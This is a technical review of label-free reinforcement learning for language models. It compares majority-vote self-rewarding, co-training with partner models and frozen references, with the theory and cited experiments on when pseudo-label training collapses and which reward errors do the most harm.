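Liu could predict a pool's accuracy to within about 1.4 points on MATH-500's 500 questions and about 5 points on GPQA's 198. Comparing two pools on the same questions helps, because only the questions that one pool gets right and the other gets wrong affect the result. Suppose there are 60 of these among 400 questions, and one pool gets 36 right while the other gets 24. The first pool leads by 3 points with a standard error of 1.9, which isn't enough to choose it with confidence.

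#### Two pools for a 3B policy

Yang and colleagues' measurements on 500 MATH problems are detailed enough to work through an example. Suppose the policy is Qwen2.5-3B and it votes alongside the reference models. The mixed pool adds Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, and the Qwen pool adds Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B.

Each model's accuracy can be calculated from the results for pairs. The sum of two models' accuracies is twice the share of problems that at least one gets right, minus the share that exactly one gets right. For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the sum is 2 × 63.0 − 31.2 = 94.8. The three pairs in a pool of three models give three such equations, which determine all three accuracies.

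In Liu's formula, two models that are both wrong give the same answer with probability s². Models in the mixed pool give the same answer on 7.3% of their joint errors, so s is 0.27. The predictions below assume random tie-breaking, and the last column shows three responses from Qwen2.5-7B for comparison.

| | Mixed pool | Qwen pool | Qwen2.5-7B, three responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each member | 51%, 44%, 29% | 51%, 65%, 52% | 65% |
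| Mean error correlation | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 7% | 12% | 20% |
| Effective votes | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Predicted accuracy of the vote | 48% | 61% | 69% |
| Questions on which at least two answers match | 48% | 66% | 78% |
| Label accuracy on those questions | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| Parameters run per round of answers | 10 billion | 12 billion | 23 billion |

The mixed pool is clearly the worst of the three, even though it has the least correlated errors, the fewest matching mistakes and the largest number of effective votes. Its members are too weak for their independence to compensate. Skipping questions on which no two answers match nearly closes the gap in label accuracy, but the mixed pool then labels fewer than half of the questions.

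Neither pool beats its own best member. The mixed pool is right on 48% of the problems, while the policy alone is right on 51%. A single response from Qwen2.5-7B is right on 65%, which is better than the Qwen pool and takes about two-thirds of the compute. But a single response provides no agreement to filter by, and three responses would take nearly twice as much compute as the Qwen pool.

These figures come from single responses. A vote over a dozen samples per model would be more accurate and would probably have more strongly correlated errors. The formula also uses one accuracy for every model in a pool, so its predictions are slightly too high for the mixed pool.

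A more serious reason for caution is that better labels didn't clearly lead to better training in this case. In Co-RL, Qwen2.5-3B did no better with the 7B model as its partner than with Llama-3.2-3B, a much less accurate reference. A test like this can rule out a pool that would mostly give wrong labels, but nobody has shown that it can rank acceptable pools.

### What agreement alone can reveal

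Without an answer key, a developer can still work out a minimum average error rate from how often the models disagree. If two models give different answers on 30% of the questions, at least one is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 15%.

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating each observer's error rates without knowing any of the true answers. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's. It then estimates how often each observer gives each answer when a particular answer is true, uses those rates to revise the provisional answers, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. The method suits multiple-choice questions better than free-form mathematics, where every question has its own set of possible answers.

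The method relies on the observers' errors being independent given the true answer. Suppose three equally accurate models answer questions with two options. If each model is right with probability a, any two agree with probability a² + (1−a)². If every pair agrees on 58% of the questions, a must be 70%, assuming the models do better than chance.

Now suppose the models are still right 70% of the time, but their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Each pair then agrees on 79% of the questions, and the same calculation puts their accuracy at 88%. Shared mistakes raise agreement just as shared knowledge does, so the calculation overestimates accuracy for the pools with the most shared error.

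This failure also occurs with real models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that on one of the sentence datasets, the Dawid–Skene method was right on 70.7% of the items and a plain majority vote on 72.0%. Dawid–Skene did 0.8 points better than the majority on another dataset and scored almost the same on the remaining two.

Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without labels by giving two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, so the share of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on their shared error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the method caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their text answers. It misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's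 answers are then consistent.

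## How the choice of references affects training collapse

Testing a pool on labelled questions measures the models as they are before training. Once training starts, the policy's mistakes change, and if the references are also training, their labels change too. Yang and colleagues analyse this process for Co-RL, one question at a time.

### A policy that learns from its own vote

Let p be the policy's chance of answering the question correctly, and treat all wrong answers as one. The policy writes K responses, of which C are correct. Putting the GRPO advantages into the update changes the policy's log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), by

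$$\pm\,\eta\,\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}$$

where η is the learning rate. The sign is plus if the pseudo-label is right and minus if it is wrong. With 3 correct responses out of 12, the change is 0.43η in one direction or the other.

Under self-rewarding, the label is right when more than half of the responses are, so the average change in p is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\text{sign}\!\left(C-\tfrac{K}{2}\right)\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right]$$

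Each count of correct responses above K/2 raises p exactly as much as the count equally far below K/2 lowers it. For example, when K is 12, nine correct responses raise p as much as three lower it. If p is above one half, nine is more likely than three, so p rises on average until it reaches 1. If p is below one half, it falls to 0.

### Two models that learn from each other

When models A and B label each other's responses, the equations become

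$$\frac{dp_A}{dt} = q(p_A)\,\varphi(p_B), \qquad \frac{dp_B}{dt} = q(p_B)\,\varphi(p_A)$$

Here φ(p) is the chance that a model's vote is right minus the chance that it is wrong. It is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below. The factor q(p) is always positive and has the same value at p and 1 − p. B's vote therefore determines which way A moves, and A's own p affects only how fast it moves.

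If one model's chance is above one half and the other's is below, the two chances move toward each other. The one that starts closer to one half crosses it first, and then both move in the same direction, so the outcome depends on whether the two starting chances add up to more than 1.

In Yang and colleagues' example of complementary models, one model starts with a 0.9 probability of answering correctly and the other with 0.2 on every question, so the starting probabilities always sum to 1.1. On a question where model A is stronger, the equations for 12 responses predict that A first falls from 0.9 to about 0.83, because model B's vote is almost always wrong, while B climbs to 0.5. After that, B's vote is right more often than wrong, and both models rise to 1.

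The example depends on that margin of 0.1. If every probability were 0.1 lower, the models would start at 0.8 and 0.1, which sum to 0.9. Self-rewarding would still leave each model right on half of the questions, but co-training would now leave both wrong on all of them.

The same harm can occur on a single question. A policy that starts at 0.7 would have reached the right answer alone. With a partner that starts at 0.2, it falls to 0.5 while the partner rises only to about 0.27, and then both fall to 0.

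By the theorem, Co-RL enlarges the region in which both models end up right, but the region in which both end up wrong grows by the same amount. If the two models' starting chances of being right were spread evenly between 0 and 1, self-rewarding would make both right on a quarter of the questions, both wrong on another quarter, and only one right on the rest. Co-RL would make both right on half and both wrong on half. Average accuracy would be 50% either way. Co-RL gives higher average accuracy than self-rewarding only if, when the models disagree, the right model's starting chance tends to be further from one half than the wrong model's.

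### A frozen reference

For a frozen reference, φ is a constant. If the reference's chance of being right is r, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = q(p)\,\varphi(r)$$

The right-hand side has the same sign for every p between 0 and 1, so the policy ends up with the reference's majority answer wherever it started. The table compares the three arrangements.

| Policy starts at | Reference starts at | Own vote | Co-trained reference | Frozen reference |
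|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | right | right | wrong |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | wrong | right | right |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | wrong | wrong | right |

Each arrangement gets two of the four cases right. Only a frozen reference rescues a policy at 0.2 when the reference is at 0.7, because the policy can't lower the reference, but it is also the only arrangement that ruins a policy at 0.9.

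These results assume fresh votes at every step. If the developer collects the votes once and stores them, chance errors matter more. A reference with a 0.55 chance of answering correctly gives a wrong majority over 12 responses about 37% of the time, and a stored wrong vote would keep pushing the policy toward the wrong answer. With fresh votes, correct majorities would outnumber wrong ones, so the votes would push the policy toward the right answer on average.

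A frozen reference is the extreme case of a slow-learning partner. In these equations the slower learner has more influence, because its vote changes less while the other model adapts to it. If the policy at 0.7 learned at 40% of its partner's rate, it would pull the partner up from 0.2 instead of being pulled down. This suggests letting the more accurate model learn more slowly, but Yang and colleagues trained their language models at the same rate.

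### Two possible answers

The theory is too pessimistic about outside references because it treats all wrong answers as one. In a real vote, a correct answer can win with well under half of the responses.

Wrong labels also do less harm when the incorrect answers vary. Suppose 6 of 12 responses are correct and the label is wrong. In the theory, the six incorrect responses all match the label, and each correct response gets an advantage of −1. If only one of the six matches the label, each correct response gets −0.30. If none match, all the advantages are zero.

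Most wrong labels from another family should be of the milder kind, because the Qwen and Llama partners rarely gave the same wrong answer before training. This may explain why Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B both improved under Co-RL even though their starting accuracies on hard MATH problems add up to only 95%.

### Independent sampling

The theory assumes that the two groups of responses are independent once the question and both models' weights are fixed. This holds by design, since each model samples on its own. Shared misconceptions don't violate the assumption, but they make both models unlikely to answer some questions correctly.

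The gain depends on how often one model has a better than even chance of solving a problem while the other has a worse than even chance. For the pairs that Yang and colleagues measured, the models' chances of solving each problem are strongly correlated, at roughly 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. So all three arrangements should lead to the same answer on most questions, and the theory predicts a much smaller gain than in the example with 0.9 and 0.2.

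### Questions treated separately

The most serious simplification is treating each question as if it evolves alone. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the language models saw each question only twice, far too few times for its own label to drive p to 0 or 1, so most of the change on any question must come from training on other questions. This is also how Qwen2.5-7B could outperform its 3B teacher, a result the frozen equation rules out if the teacher's votes are the only influence.

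The single-question picture is more accurate when a model trains on only one question. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, 100 times over, with a reward for confident responses. On 22 problems, the model's answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain. On the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong.

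They then trained the model on single problems where the best-rewarded response was mostly wrong, and it began to solve two unseen problems. These were the two that training had corrected in the first experiment, so the model was probably close to solving them already. In a broader and more convincing test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the policy's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained it on its own votes. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved.

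Wilson and colleagues explain how this can happen. Each wrong label adds an error to the batch's update. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their total grows only with the square root of their number, while the useful updates share a direction and eventually grow in proportion to theirs. Let R be the size of the misdirected part of the update relative to the update from true answers. Then

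$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{m_e^2}{m_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\tau_e}{1+(B-1)\,\tau_g}$$

where B is the number of questions in the batch and ε is the share with wrong labels. The typical sizes of one question's error and of its true update are $m_e$ and $m_g$. The average cosine between two questions' errors is $\tau_e$, and between their true updates $\tau_g$.

Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong, the typical sizes are equal, and $\tau_g$ is 0.0079, the value Wilson and colleagues measured for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. If the errors are unrelated, R falls from 0.29 with 256 questions to 0.06 with 10,000. If the errors have an average cosine of 0.045, R is 0.56 with 256 questions and 0.60 with 10,000, so a larger batch doesn't help.

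A cosine of 0.045 is realistic for errors that follow a common rule. When Wilson and colleagues flipped about 31% of the true rewards according to response length, the errors had a cosine of 0.042, and the expected update pointed slightly away from the true update. For majority-vote errors, the cosine was 0.0003, no higher than for random rewards. On all five models they tested, the expected update from the policy's own vote pointed, within the margin of error, in the same direction as the update from true answers.

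This helps explain why self-rewarding works at first, but it explains little about collapse. The main training runs lasted only about 20 steps. The comparison also excludes questions on which all the responses were right or all were wrong, because rewards based on the true answers produce no update there. When every response is wrong, a majority vote can still push the policy toward a wrong answer, and these questions may contribute to collapse.

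The errors accumulated slightly faster over time than unrelated errors would. Their cosine between different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true updates. After 20 steps, training on its own labels had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers had raised it to 84.5%.

References should be chosen by whether their mistakes follow a pattern across questions. A reference that always rounds decimals or favors one answer letter could do more harm than a less accurate one with scattered errors. Testing for this with Wilson and colleagues' method takes little compute, because one set of stored gradients is enough to compare any number of label sources, but the method needs true answers for the questions used.

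### When self-rewarding collapses

The single-question theory predicts collapse only if the policy's probability of answering correctly starts below one half on nearly every question. Otherwise, accuracy under self-rewarding should settle at the share of questions that started above one half. A policy that answers 0 to everything must have learned that answer on some questions and carried it over to others.

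In real runs, performance typically rises and then falls. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics questions, and at first rewarding agreement with the model's own vote worked as well as rewarding agreement with the true answers. The reward then kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell, within a run of about 260 steps. Changing the temperature, batch size, number of responses or drift penalty mostly affected when the fall came. With the most stable settings, it came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the questions.

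In experiments by He and colleagues, training unexpectedly stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions and collapsed with 512 or more. The datasets ranged from 32 to 16,384 questions, and each run lasted 600 steps of 32 questions, so the policy saw each question 600 times in the smallest dataset and about once in the largest.

Repetition alone therefore can't be the cause of collapse, although Wilson et al. suggest errors may build up when a model revisits the same questions. He et al. propose that a small set of questions lets the model memorise isolated answers, while a large set changes its general behavior. The policy moved at least twice as far from its starting point with 512 questions as with 32.

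The starting model also affects whether and how soon training collapses. The reward accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to nearly zero by step 200, and that of the Llama-3.1-8B base model by step 40. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already trained on worked solutions, stayed above 80% throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. He et al. suggest using the collapse step to choose a base model and say this needs no labels. However, they define the collapse step as the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%, and measuring reward accuracy requires true answers.

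All these experiments used rewards from a single model. He et al. place RLCCF, which pools several models' votes, in the same broad class as self-rewarding, but they didn't train a pool of models, so their results don't show that RLCCF would collapse too.

### Co-RL's training curves

Yang and colleagues found that when each model trained on its own vote, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed late and sharply, while Llama-3.1-8B declined steadily. Qwen's pseudo-labels also became less accurate. When the two models labelled each other's responses, label accuracy held up and test accuracy kept improving. At the end of training, each model scored about 22 points higher on MATH-500 than when it trained on its own vote.

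The same methods look very different in the main results, where Co-RL+ leads TTRL on MATH-500 by only 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. These TTRL scores probably come from checkpoints saved before the decline. Yang and colleagues state this for Granite-3.3-2B, whose self-rewarding run also collapsed.

The difference between 2 and 22 points matters in practice because a developer with some labelled questions could stop a self-rewarding run at its peak and lose little, but one without labels couldn't tell when to stop. A separate reference may be more useful for protecting against a late collapse than for raising peak accuracy.

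The two 3B models did not collapse when trained on their own votes, though they performed worse than Co-RL for most of training. Confidence-based rewards failed more severely. With RENT, the differences between rewards nearly vanished, responses grew to the 3,072-token limit, and accuracy then collapsed.

The evidence is weaker that stability requires a reference from a different family. Agreement rose faster and further in pairs of identical models than in pairs from different families, but Yang and colleagues report collapses only for self-rewarding methods, not for identical pairs. In other experiments, a teacher whose weights were a moving average of the policy's also prevented collapse. Taking the labels from separate weights may therefore provide most of the protection, and using a different family may add some accuracy.

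#### How long the runs were

The language models trained for two passes over the data, with 128 questions per step. Even if Yang and colleagues had used all 12,500 MATH problems instead of only the harder ones, training would have taken fewer than 200 steps and covered at most 25,000 questions, counting repeats. The vision-language models trained for one pass.

These runs were long enough to compare Co-RL with TTRL, which failed on Qwen2.5-7B within the same number of steps, but too short to show whether Co-RL prevents collapse or only delays it. He and colleagues' most stable self-rewarding runs lasted about 68,000 presentations before they failed. They used a different model and different training questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a run of similar length would be a reasonable minimum for claiming that co-training is stable.

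### Which wrong rewards do the most damage

References can also change the kind of errors in the reward. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* tests three properties of a faulty reward separately by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic, using true rewards corrupted in controlled ways.

The simplest property is reward noise, the average difference between the reward given and the true reward. For rewards of 0 and 1, this is one minus reward accuracy. More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and training collapsed when noise was high.

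At the same total noise, rewarding wrong responses (over-reward) did more harm than failing to reward correct ones (under-reward). Under-reward mostly weakens the push toward correct answers, whereas over-reward gives wrong answers a positive advantage.

Coupling measures how closely the reward matches what the policy's own vote would have given, so it is complete under self-rewarding. Stronger coupling helped when the policy's majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. An ideal reference would therefore agree with the policy exactly when the policy is right, which requires it to be competent as well as independent.

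A further experiment began with ordinary self-rewarding and used the true answers to correct some of the wrong rewards during training.

| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Correcting 30% of the over-rewards helped as much as correcting all of the under-rewards. This comparison somewhat favors over-reward corrections because there are usually more of them to make. Whenever the majority answer is wrong, at least as many responses match it as give the correct answer. Over-rewards also appeared more harmful in the experiments at equal total noise, which don't have this bias.

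When the majority answer is wrong, correcting every over-reward to 0 leaves all the responses with a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from the question. The full correction, which gave the 96.0% result, is therefore equivalent to skipping every question with a wrong label. It worked at least as well as training on true answers, which gave 93.2% in the paper's main arithmetic results.

A wrong label from an outside reference is equally harmless if it matches none of the policy's responses, so this result is the best experimental evidence for choosing references that make different mistakes from the policy.

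These findings seem to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that majority-vote errors mostly cancel. The tasks may explain the difference. Arithmetic with several operators and long numbers probably produces systematic mistakes, such as applying operations in the wrong order, which would push the updates in a common direction. Neither study measured both effects on the same data. The arithmetic results avoid the usual concern that Qwen models improve under almost any reward, because random rewards brought no improvement there.

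RLER, the paper's own method, used only two copies of one base model and still reduced noise, over-reward and coupling on wrong answers. It also made training steadier, as accuracy variance around the best checkpoint of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 32 to 73 with self-rewarding, depending on the sampling temperature, and 1 to 2 with RLER. This again suggests that references from the same family can stabilise training if they learn separately.

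### Whether co-trained models can agree on a wrong answer

In Yang and colleagues' theory, two models that always give the same wrong answer are in a stable state. Each earns the full reward, and a small change in either one's answers doesn't break the agreement. The same would be true of two models that both answer 0 to every question.

Co-RL rewards each model for matching the other's vote, so neither gains directly from becoming easier to match. Training could still collapse indirectly if both models tend to guess 0 or 1 on questions they can't solve. Those guesses will sometimes match and earn rewards, and both models could start giving them on questions they can solve. A partner from another family helps only if its default guesses are different. A frozen reference doesn't change during training, so a model that answered 0 everywhere would be rewarded only on questions where the reference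 already answers 0.

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of convergence, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with InternVL3.5-8B in a single vision-language run. Agreement between the models stayed well below 100% throughout, while the accuracy of the labels they gave each other rose steadily. These results rule out a general collapse to one easy answer during that run, but the models could still have increasingly agreed on particular mistakes, because overall label accuracy can rise while some errors become permanent.

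A better measure would be wrong agreement throughout training, but Yang and colleagues measured wrong agreement only before training. Their pairs of language models ended with agreement rates between 60% and 80%, far from the complete agreement that the theory predicts, so nobody has yet seen what happens near that point.

RLER's results are a small warning about using copies of one model as references. The revised paper confirms that the copies start from identical weights. Their joint vote was 0.5 points more accurate than the average copy at the start of training, 4.9 points at 40% of training, and 2.1 points at the end. The copies' answer distributions remained nearly as different as before. The late drop may be harmless, since better models leave fewer errors for a vote to correct. But the copies may also have increasingly shared the errors that remained, and the published figures aren't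 enough to distinguish the two explanations.
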